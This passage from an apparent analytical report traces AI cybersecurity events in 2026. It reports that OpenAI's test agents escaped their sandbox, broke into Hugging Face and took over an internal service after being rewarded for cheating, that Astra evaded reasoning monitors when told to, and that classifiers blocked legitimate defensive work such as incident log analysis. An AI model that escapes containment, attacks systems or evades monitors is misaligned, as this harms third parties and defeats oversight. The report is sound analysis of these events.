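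Glasswing members, American or not, therefore lost Mythos 5 three days after its release. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models were unaffected, which would include the older Mythos Preview. That may have limited the effect in Europe, where the European Commission had confirmed on 1 June an agreement on access to Mythos (PPC Land, 2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would have needed an American licence to use Mythos 5. Anthropic did not mention ENISA in either of its statements about the order.

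Losing Fable 5 mattered less to defenders because its safeguards already blocked much security work. Still, the order left them with less capability, although its stated aim was to preserve a lead over attackers.

### The government's case and the objections to it

Reporters described the letter's reasoning differently. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. A Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times (2026) found nothing in the letter to show why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right, since Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence that it was real or growing.

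Officials gave a fuller explanation in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The White House said the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. After Amazon's report, officials thought Anthropic was dismissing a serious warning. They accused it of failing to "honor" the new executive order and of releasing Fable 5 knowing that someone might get past its safeguards. A White House official said, "Our number one priority is innovation but our hands were tied".

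An official also told Axios that the order singled out Anthropic because the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats. None of them surpassed the bar that Mythos had set, the official said, and any model at that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could make sure its own security systems were ready. This applies the urgency argument to the state's own defences. Bessent worried that attackers with such a model could threaten the global financial system.

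In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He said it was based on the government's own assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made such assessments. He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to.

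Anthropic disputed most of this. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had withdrawn the foreign organisation's access without being threatened, and had never refused to address Amazon's findings. Anthropic also said that the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. The company had always acknowledged that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It aimed instead to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to catch the users who succeeded.

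Amazon's researchers had used the jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's best evidence was its report that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It said every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep these abilities from a foreign intelligence service.

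The government could still have been right to worry. Officials may have feared that a narrow jailbreak would lead to a broader one, and Anthropic itself expected someone to find a broad one eventually. A suspension can also be reversed, unlike the release of a model's weights. But the order did not address the danger of jailbreaks well, because American criminals can use them too and the letter did not restrict Americans. If the danger was Chinese military intelligence, it is hard to see why the letter also had to cover a British hospital or a German employee in San Francisco.

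Many security specialists thought the order harmed the people it was supposed to protect. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and found that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. She told Axios that all AI models need to help defenders in this way "or we won't be able to scale our defense against attackers". The Decoder reported that she called the order "an own goal". More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Nvidia had an interest in the outcome because it was a Glasswing partner, but the objection is based on the dual-use problem, which affects every capable model.

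### "Months, not years"

On 22 June, with both models still offline, the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies published a joint warning, the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026). The agencies predict that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, adding, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They also warn that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years".

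The first sentence is a forecast of what AI models will be able to do, and the second is about planning. For example, a bank might assume that it has a month to install a patch, but faster exploit-writing could make that assumption wrong long before the bank's next annual review. The agencies did not predict a wave of attacks, or give a date for one, in either sentence.

NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* turned the warning into a prediction of when attacks might come. The article quotes the sentence about capabilities, but its opening line says AI models may overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses "in a matter of months". It also attributes the warning to a Five Eyes council that oversees intelligence services, not to the cybersecurity agencies whose leaders signed it. The agencies' wording partly explains the error about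 timing, since "the timeline" is easy to misread on its own. Other outlets avoided that error. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* wrote that capabilities would change within months, and SecurityBrief UK accurately reported the line about outdated assumptions.

The misreading matters because an autumn with few attacks would count against NTD's version but would show little about whether organisations' assumptions had gone out of date. The headline also made AI-assisted attacks sound like a future threat, although the agencies wrote that adversaries were "already using AI to move faster and more effectively".

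The agencies recommended measures that they admitted were "not new": disconnecting systems that do not need to be online, patching faster, replacing unsupported equipment, limiting who can log in, and rehearsing for a breach. This is good advice whether attackers catch up in six months or three years, so it depends less on the forecast than the statement's tone suggests. The statement relied on the claims about rapidly improving models and the need for prompt repairs, but it gave defenders no new capability. It urged them to use AI, and two American agencies, the NSA and CISA, signed it while the US government was keeping the other four countries from using Anthropic's newest models.

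### Two lists of approved users

Access began to return on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government knew who would be using it. Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that these users were a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

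Four days later Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it would also make Fable 5 block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards before and after the change and found both versions extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because Kessler had pointed to CAISI when lawmakers asked who had assessed the risk.

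Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for testing. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale to rate how serious a jailbreak is. One criterion is how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on that criterion, and an agreed scale might have prevented some of the dispute.

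Some defenders had to wait longer for Mythos 5. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still working with the government on access for Glasswing's other partners, including the international ones.

OpenAI's next model went through a similar process without a legal order. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while the administration built the testing process that the June order required. The government wanted to test the security of new models before they became widely available. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

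On 26 June OpenAI therefore gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said publicly only that it had told the government which companies were taking part. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

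The limit applied to all three versions of the model. One of them, Terra, cost half as much as GPT-5.5, which was already public, and performed about as well, so withholding it could hardly protect anyone from a new ability. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a wider release but objected to making it permanent. The company wrote in a blog post, quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, that such a process "keeps the best tools" from cyber defenders and others who need them.

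The request relied on the idea that a few trusted users should get a new model first, but in the short run it gave most defenders less access. Thousands of people had already passed OpenAI's own checks, and most of them had to keep using older models. The harm was probably small because the restriction lasted 13 days. Nobody has published what the government's tests found in that time.

GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July. A White House official denied that the government had cleared it, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). Later that month, however, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to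 limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary process. Critics were already calling this arrangement licensing in practice.

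## July to September 2026: the campaign about a closing window

On 16 July, a week after GPT-5.6 became generally available, Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, reported a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder as an AI agent, a model that carries out a long series of steps without a person directing each one. The company informed law enforcement but did not know who was behind the attack or which model they had used.

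Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. Over the next six weeks, the company delayed a new model, its president wrote an essay urging every organisation to hurry, and it led an open letter with the same message.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models build exploits for known flaws. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had cut the models off from the internet except for a service that let them install software. Instead of solving the problems, the models got onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and broke in to get them. They used login details that people had left exposed online and previously unknown flaws.

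Most of the dates below come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents start leaving each other notes in an internal software service, and some reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test but decide not to stop the test. |
| 5–7 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of the software service. They take it offline, and cyber tests resume two days later. |
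| 8 July | Agents find another way onto the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has already stopped the intruder, announces the attack. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alarm and connects it to Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or datasets. In a later reconstruction covering about 17,600 actions, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company estimated that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems, which fits OpenAI's dates. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored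 secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Two models took part. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on public sale, but a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the work.

### What the two companies concluded

When Hugging Face wrote that autonomous AI attacks were "no longer theoretical", it still thought a criminal might be responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI similarly concluded that the skills models had shown in simulations also worked on real systems, and that such incidents would probably become more common. In the August report, OpenAI advised companies to treat attacks by groups of cooperating agents as a credible near-term threat.

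The incident did fill a gap in the evidence. Hugging Face had monitoring for intruders, which AISI's simulated networks in the spring lacked, and the agents still got a long way in. But the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack, and AI analysis of the logs took hours instead of the usual days. The agents had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day. That fairly ordinary improvement might have cut the attack short if it had been in place earlier.

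OpenAI also found that some of its agents had earned rewards in training for cheating by unintended routes, which encouraged them to do it again. When the company later reran such tests with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software around the model, the tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about ordinary customers but less so about criminals, who can run an open-weight model with whatever instructions they like.

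The programmer Simon Willison drew a different lesson, calling the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms software security. Hugging Face's investigators had first tried frontier models, but the safeguards blocked them, so they had to use an open-weight Chinese model instead.

### The delay of Astra

On 7 August, seventeen days after taking responsibility for the break-in, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

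By then, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored.

OpenAI's framework requires a halt at the Critical level, but the company stopped only parts of the work. It carried on with smaller experiments under tighter controls, and restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

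OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. The model might have seen those flaws in its training data, so staff built a new test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both from flaws it had discovered itself. These results are far better evidence than the contest scores behind OpenAI's warning of December 2025. However, OpenAI described such exploits in two systems, while the threshold requires them in "many" critical systems.

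OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the delay. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme got it first, and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI's August announcement did not give an original release date, so it is hard to tell how much time the extra work added.

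OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more firmly, and in jailbreak tests it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers checked for misuse, and a separate monitor could stop an agent that seemed to exceed its instructions. In a test modelled on the July break-in, Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Ordinary users could have Astra review code for security problems but not write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got access to its advanced cyber abilities, and other approved defenders were to follow.

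At the launch, OpenAI disclosed a weakness in one of these layers. The monitor relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes completed acts of sabotage without detection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the launch's most important safety findings. In the company's other tests, Astra broke rules less often than Sol when nobody had told it to break them, which matters more for everyday use. But OpenAI, which was waiting to sell the model, also judged whether these safeguards were good enough.

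The delay also hurt defenders. For most of August, OpenAI urged them to hurry while withholding its best tool for the job. That was reasonable if the public models were good enough for them to start with, as Brockman told his readers they were.

### "The Defender's Window"

Brockman published his essay on 17 August. Its case for hurrying depends on four claims, and some have much better evidence than others.

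He begins with the break-in, which he calls a "peek" at what "a typical threat actor" will be able to do in the coming months. The attack shows that the ability exists, but it is less certain that typical attackers will soon have it. An unreleased prototype carried out most of the attack, OpenAI had turned off its safeguards, and the models used what the company called a substantial amount of computing power just to get onto the internet. An ordinary criminal in August had none of those advantages. The comparison is more plausible because GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part, though its normal safeguards would have hindered a criminal.

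Criminals are supposed to catch up with the prototype through open-weight models, which Brockman says are "only a few months behind the frontier" in cyber skills. He offers no test results for this. Outside evidence from July also suggests a short gap, but in general ability. After the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* estimated the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine. Brockman had estimated that China was about four months behind in overall development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. A few months is a reasonable but untested guess for cyber skills, because a model can match the frontier at writing web pages and still trail it at building exploits.

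He also predicted that another open-weight model would appear at the end of August and would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model or explain how he knew what it could do. The date made his claim easy to check, unlike nearly everything else that companies wrote about the window that summer.

Brockman's optimism about defence depends largely on a story about his personal website. ChatGPT found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. He admits that many of them probably weren't exploitable on their own. The site is also unusually easy to repair, because its only owner can approve any change immediately and nobody suffers if it goes down for an afternoon.

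OpenAI's *The Defense Factory* describes an internal sprint to repair the company's own systems, in which more than 250 people worked across more than 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, and Codex, the company's programming agent, wrote all the fixes. But 37% of the findings were duplicates, and early on staff had to work out by hand which team owned each problem. Later checks found that some of the fixes engineers had accepted weren't running on the company's machines. OpenAI had these problems even with 250 people, so a hospital with two technicians can't expect an agent to clear its backlog in an hour.

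The second half of the essay gives companies ten steps:

1. Get support from the leadership and rehearse an attack.
2. Give the security team an AI agent.
3. Equip the agent with specialist security instructions.
4. Check the company's own systems, starting with those exposed to the internet.
5. Work through the existing backlog of flaws.
6. Check new code for security problems before it goes into use.
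7. Have the agent write and test fixes, with people reviewing the important ones.
8. Automate the sorting of alerts a little at a time.
9. Prepare an AI-assisted way to investigate a break-in before one happens.
10. Encourage staff to experiment.

Most of these steps are sensible even if attackers take years to catch up. Several deal with repair, but those help a company that writes its own software much more than a water plant whose pumps run on a supplier's code.

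The essay is partly an advertisement, and Brockman is fairly open about it. He warns that he will mention OpenAI's technology and adds that "there are plenty of competitors in the ecosystem to evaluate as well". In the second step he recommends Codex "or another capable" tool. In the ninth he tells readers to apply for Trusted Access for Cyber and get approval to use GPT-Daybreak-Blue, and he mentions no alternative. Hugging Face, which had just been through a real investigation, advised companies to have a capable model ready that they can run on their own machines, so that no provider's safeguards can lock the team out and the attacker's data and stolen passwords stay within the company.

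### The open letter of 27 August

Ten days after the essay, more than 100 organisations signed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several large security companies. Hugging Face also signed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter*. The signatories wrote that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, and made requests of four groups.

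| Group | What the signatories ask it to do |
|---|---|
| Every organisation | Make security an immediate priority for its leaders, fix the worst weaknesses first and check that the fixes work. Use cheaper models for broad searches and frontier models for the hardest problems. |
| Security and technology companies | Test defences continuously against frontier AI, build tools that infrastructure operators can use, help install them, and share intelligence about attackers. |
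| Governments | Coordinate the response, fund essential services that lack staff or money, speed up the expansion of trusted access, and impose costs on attackers. |
| Frontier AI companies | Provide "responsible model access", significant funding, training and hands-on support. Make AI agents traceable, and share tools and threat assessments. |

The request for faster trusted access goes to governments, although OpenAI and Anthropic run the best-known programmes. It helps explain this that US officials were deciding in June which organisations could use Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. The companies ask much less of themselves on access. "Responsible model access" could describe either Anthropic's list of chosen partners in April or OpenAI's thousands of verified users, so both companies could sign without settling their disagreement.

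Much of the advice follows OpenAI's recent experience. The signatories want every organisation to treat security like an emergency that comes before "everything except critical business operations", the same words OpenAI used for its internal sprint. The advice on cheaper models is close to what AISLE argued in April.

The letter gives very little evidence. It contains no figures, no estimate of the capability lag and no account of the July break-in. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) supplied some of the missing background by connecting the warning to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models had all broken into outside systems during tests. Those incidents support the claim about what models can do, but they are little evidence of how many criminals will have similar models by the winter.

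Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) pointed out that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments. This is a serious weakness in a document warning that time is short. The signatories proposed useful measures of progress, such as how many organisations have protection and whether fixes work, but nobody set a target for either.

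OpenAI answered part of this criticism the following week in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which offered $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber tools, along with training and technical help. That is nominally ten times the credits Anthropic promised in April. As with Anthropic's credits, much of the value is in access to the company's own product, so the sum doesn't show how much OpenAI will spend or how many flaws anyone will fix.

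### How the warning changed after April

In April, Anthropic had described a threat to economies, public safety and national security, and named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as the states to worry about. By late August the companies were talking about hospitals and water plants. They wanted many more defenders to have capable AI, and they wanted governments to pay for some of it.

| | Anthropic's April announcement | The August letter |
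|---|---|---|
| Who is in danger | Mainly economies, public safety and national security | Mainly the companies and public services that communities depend on |
| What the coming months will bring | Substantially more capable AI | Far more widespread and sophisticated attacks |
| What to do | Let selected organisations secure critical software with a restricted model | Get cyber-capable AI to more defenders, with funding and practical help |

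Some of this is a change of emphasis. Anthropic had mentioned attacks on hospitals in April, and OpenAI had already favoured wide access and written of "a limited window of time". The more important difference is that the August signatories forecast attacks within months. When Anthropic wrote of "months" in April, it was referring to AI capabilities, and the Five Eyes agencies did much the same in June, although NTD wrongly reported that they had forecast attacks.

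The deadline also became vaguer as the language became more urgent. In June, Anthropic had given a range of 6 to 12 months before rivals caught up. In August the window was "narrowing" in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), "open now" in Brockman's essay a week later, and "limited" in the letter. The undated page about OpenAI's internal sprint describes it as "closing". Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* also says the window to build an advantage "is open now". None of these phrases came with a closing date, so readers could not tell whether less time was left in late August than at the start of the month. Press coverage sometimes made the wording more urgent. Coker (2026), in *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*, put "narrowing window" in quotation marks, though the signatories had written "limited window".

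OpenAI's view of open-weight models had also become harder to follow. In late July it joined Google, Microsoft and others in signing an industry letter supporting them, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. Three weeks later Brockman warned that the next open-weight model would make attacks worse. A company can hold both views, since open-weight models also help defenders, as Hugging Face had just shown. But readers who saw only the August warning would not have known that OpenAI had recently supported such models.

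### Who was selling the remedy

The campaign had an obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI's models had carried out the attack, and OpenAI was offering products to protect against similar attacks. On 10 August, three days after the Astra announcement, it launched a more permissive security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also let firms such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco build its models into services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco then signed the letter calling for more spending on defence, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*.

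Three security specialists criticised the letter in CPO Magazine's *“Limited Window” to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort*. Jake Williams of IANS Research thought the AI companies were changing the story from "we screwed up" to the claim that nobody could prevent such attacks. Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security company Xcape, saw a little of "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution" in the letter. He wanted proof that public money had first paid for basics such as backups and taking industrial controllers off the internet. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security asked why companies that earn billions from security did not give some free services to towns that can't afford them.

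Williams's charge fits the letter better than it fits OpenAI's other statements. A day before the letter came out, OpenAI had published a long account of its own failures, including staff's failure to act on an alarm in June. Brockman wrote that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. OpenAI also lost time and money by pausing training and delaying Astra, which makes publicity seem a less likely motive.

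In OpenAI's defence, it had direct evidence of the danger. Few organisations have ever held detailed logs of AI agents breaking into a live company, and keeping the lesson secret would have been worse than sharing it. Hugging Face also gives the warning some independent support, because it reached a similar view of the threat before it knew that OpenAI was involved. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face trusted access, so the company's signature on the letter is less independent than its July report.

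But evidence of the danger doesn't show that defenders need a particular product. Hugging Face's experience supports using AI to detect and investigate attacks, and the model that did the investigating was a free download. OpenAI's own repairs after the break-in relied heavily on old-fashioned measures much like those McFarlane was asking for, such as isolating systems from each other and limiting what each account can do.

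The signatories asked frontier companies to make agents traceable and to share their monitoring practices. They barely mentioned keeping dangerous tests off the internet and did not ask the companies to do it, though that precaution would have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face.

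## April to October 2026: what the models refuse, and for whom

The August letter asked AI companies for "responsible model access" but did not specify which requests a model should answer for users without special approval. The companies had been working that out since April through the safeguards on their public models. Security specialists mostly learned of these limits when a model refused a request.

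### One question about a worm

In May the writer who runs AppSec Santa, a one-person publication on software security, asked Claude Code about a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself. The worm had arrived in a hijacked version of a tool from the password manager Bitwarden, and it searched infected computers for login tokens to AI coding assistants, including Claude Code. The writer wanted to know where the worm looked and where it sent what it found. Claude Code blocked the question and linked to an application form for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

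The author applied at noon, citing published research on the worm, and had approval by 3:27 p.m. This time Claude Code explained what the worm stole, how it received commands and how it stayed on a machine.

This is one person's account, and the author reconstructed the question from memory, but it shows fairly clearly that a classifier stopped the question before the model could answer, and that approval lifted the block. If the model's training had caused the refusal, approval would probably have made no difference, because the model was the same in the afternoon as in the morning.

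Like other dual-use requests, this one gave the classifier little evidence of intent, because the same explanation could help someone detect this worm or write a new one. The author thought the block was the right decision, though a block is easier to accept when users can get approval in an afternoon.

Anthropic itself was inconsistent on such questions. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic listed taking malware apart as a harmless activity that the model's classifiers should allow. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warned users of its newer public models that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis. Since the July list describes what the company wanted and the October page describes what users should expect, the difference suggests that harmless and harmful requests are hard to separate automatically.

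### Opus 4.7 and the first verification programme

On 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with the safeguards that stopped the worm question. Anthropic had promised to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model, and Opus 4.7 was the first such model. During training, the company experimented with reducing the model's cyber skills without reducing its other abilities. It also added classifiers that block risky requests, and it opened the Cyber Verification Program to professionals whose work the classifiers would interrupt.

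Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the help page for the programme's first version, divides blocked requests into two groups. "Prohibited" covers work with little or no defensive use, such as writing ransomware. "High risk dual use" covers work such as exploiting a flaw or building tools for authorised attacks. Approval lifted only the dual-use blocks. The programme was free and had a single level of access. Anthropic aimed to answer applications within two business days and required applicants to let it retain their data.

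Anthropic expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work by approved ones. Its *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself mean that the user broke the rules.

SC Media, summarising a report in The Register, counted more than 30 complaints in April from Claude Code users who said the safeguards had flagged harmless content, including prompts in Russian and teaching material for a cybersecurity course. Some users said the system ignored their approved exemptions when they used the model through its API. The classifiers' error rate can't be worked out from these complaints, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many requests the classifiers handled and people rarely file a report when a model answers normally.

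Helton (2026) gives a more worrying account in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Helton, who works in red teaming (simulating attacks for clients), was blocked while researching new settings in Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Anthropic approved Helton's application a few days later and warned that ransomware was still prohibited, but Claude Code then wrote ransomware for Helton.

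One user's experience can't establish what was typical, but if this was, the first version of the system could block a researcher's question about settings and still let through what Anthropic most wanted to prevent. The experience does show that enforcing a "prohibited" label depended on a classifier or the model detecting the request each time. Helton also thought the identity check "wasn't exactly robust". Helton compared the programme with the rules that make banks verify their customers and watch for unusual transactions, and wondered whether Anthropic was partly protecting itself from lawsuits.

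### Fable 5 and the safety margin

In June Anthropic went much further with Fable 5. Its classifiers were supposed to sort requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wanted Fable 5's classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing malware, sabotaging physical equipment, hiding from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts |
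| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but still block a large share |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to a break-in, taking malware apart | Allow, though some blocks will happen by mistake |

Many of the mistakes were deliberate, because Anthropic set the classifiers to block requests it knew were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would slip through. It called these extra blocked requests a "safety margin", and made Fable 5's margin much larger than any earlier model's. A wide margin also makes a jailbreak less useful, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless answers.

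According to SC Media, the safeguards had two stages. One screened the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request) for signs of misuse, and the other used a separate classifier. Opus 4.8 usually took over flagged requests, so users could still get an answer, though Opus 4.8 had its own safeguards.

Security researchers noticed the guardrails at once. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) quoted Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force team as saying that the model rejected anything even tangentially about security, including a request to read a blog post. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on break-ins and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Both were describing their first days with the model, but Lee's tasks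 sound like those in Anthropic's "benign" row.

The rule about finding flaws ties the default to what rival models can do. Fable 5 was supposed to withhold only the flaws that other widely available models would miss. As those models improve, the rule should allow more, so a developer that followed it would relax its defaults about as fast as attackers caught up. In practice, a classifier has to evaluate the request before anyone knows what the search will find or whether a rival model could have found it too. That is a good reason for a wide margin, but it also means that many cases depend on the margin rather than the rule.

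Anthropic loosened its restrictions within weeks. When it released Opus 5 on 24 July, it expected the model's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, SecurityWeek reported. Anyone could use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the readable text that programmers write. Anthropic still blocked users from searching for them in compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software is distributed, and from penetration testing and writing exploits.

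Opus 5 found flaws almost as well as Mythos 5 but was considerably worse at exploiting them, so Anthropic had some reason to trust more users with it. The new line also favours defenders, who normally have the source code of their own products when outsiders do not. Defenders gain less of an advantage with open-source software, because attackers can read that code too. A hospital that buys its software usually has only the compiled version, so the relaxed default helped the hospital's suppliers more than the hospital itself.

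### What happened to Hugging Face's investigators

The best-known refusal of the year came during the response to the July break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the company turned to a Chinese model after an American one proved unusable, and Hugging Face's disclosure largely confirms this. The company's team first sent its logs to frontier models through their commercial interfaces. The logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then analysed the logs on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai.

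Hugging Face did not name the providers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a later news summary, identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is correct, Anthropic's safeguards stopped log analysis during a real break-in weeks after the company listed log analysis and incident response as benign.

Approval might have solved the problem, but only if Hugging Face already had it. Anthropic's target for approvals at the time was two business days. A company that found an intruder on a Saturday and applied immediately might have had to wait until the end of Tuesday, and OpenAI's agents had needed only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. AppSec Santa's author was approved in three and a half hours, which would be far more useful, but a company can't count on approval that fast.

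This episode shows that a default can fail a defender at a critical time. People went beyond the evidence when they concluded that criminals easily get around the same default, because OpenAI had switched off the attacking models' safeguards for a test. Hugging Face did not know this when it wrote its account, and supposed that the attacker had used either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. It still wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it sent its complaints to the providers.

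Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines, so the stolen login details in the logs stayed there. The only default safeguards were whatever refusals Z.ai had trained into the model. A criminal with the model's files and enough hardware can also run it without any other default safeguards.

### Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red and the completion test

On 10 August, less than a month after that disclosure, OpenAI reorganised its own programme into two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model, without the separate systems that screen cybersecurity requests. OpenAI recommends it for most defensive work, including malware analysis and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained to find flaws, test exploits and do similar work. The newest of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do some of these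 tasks better.

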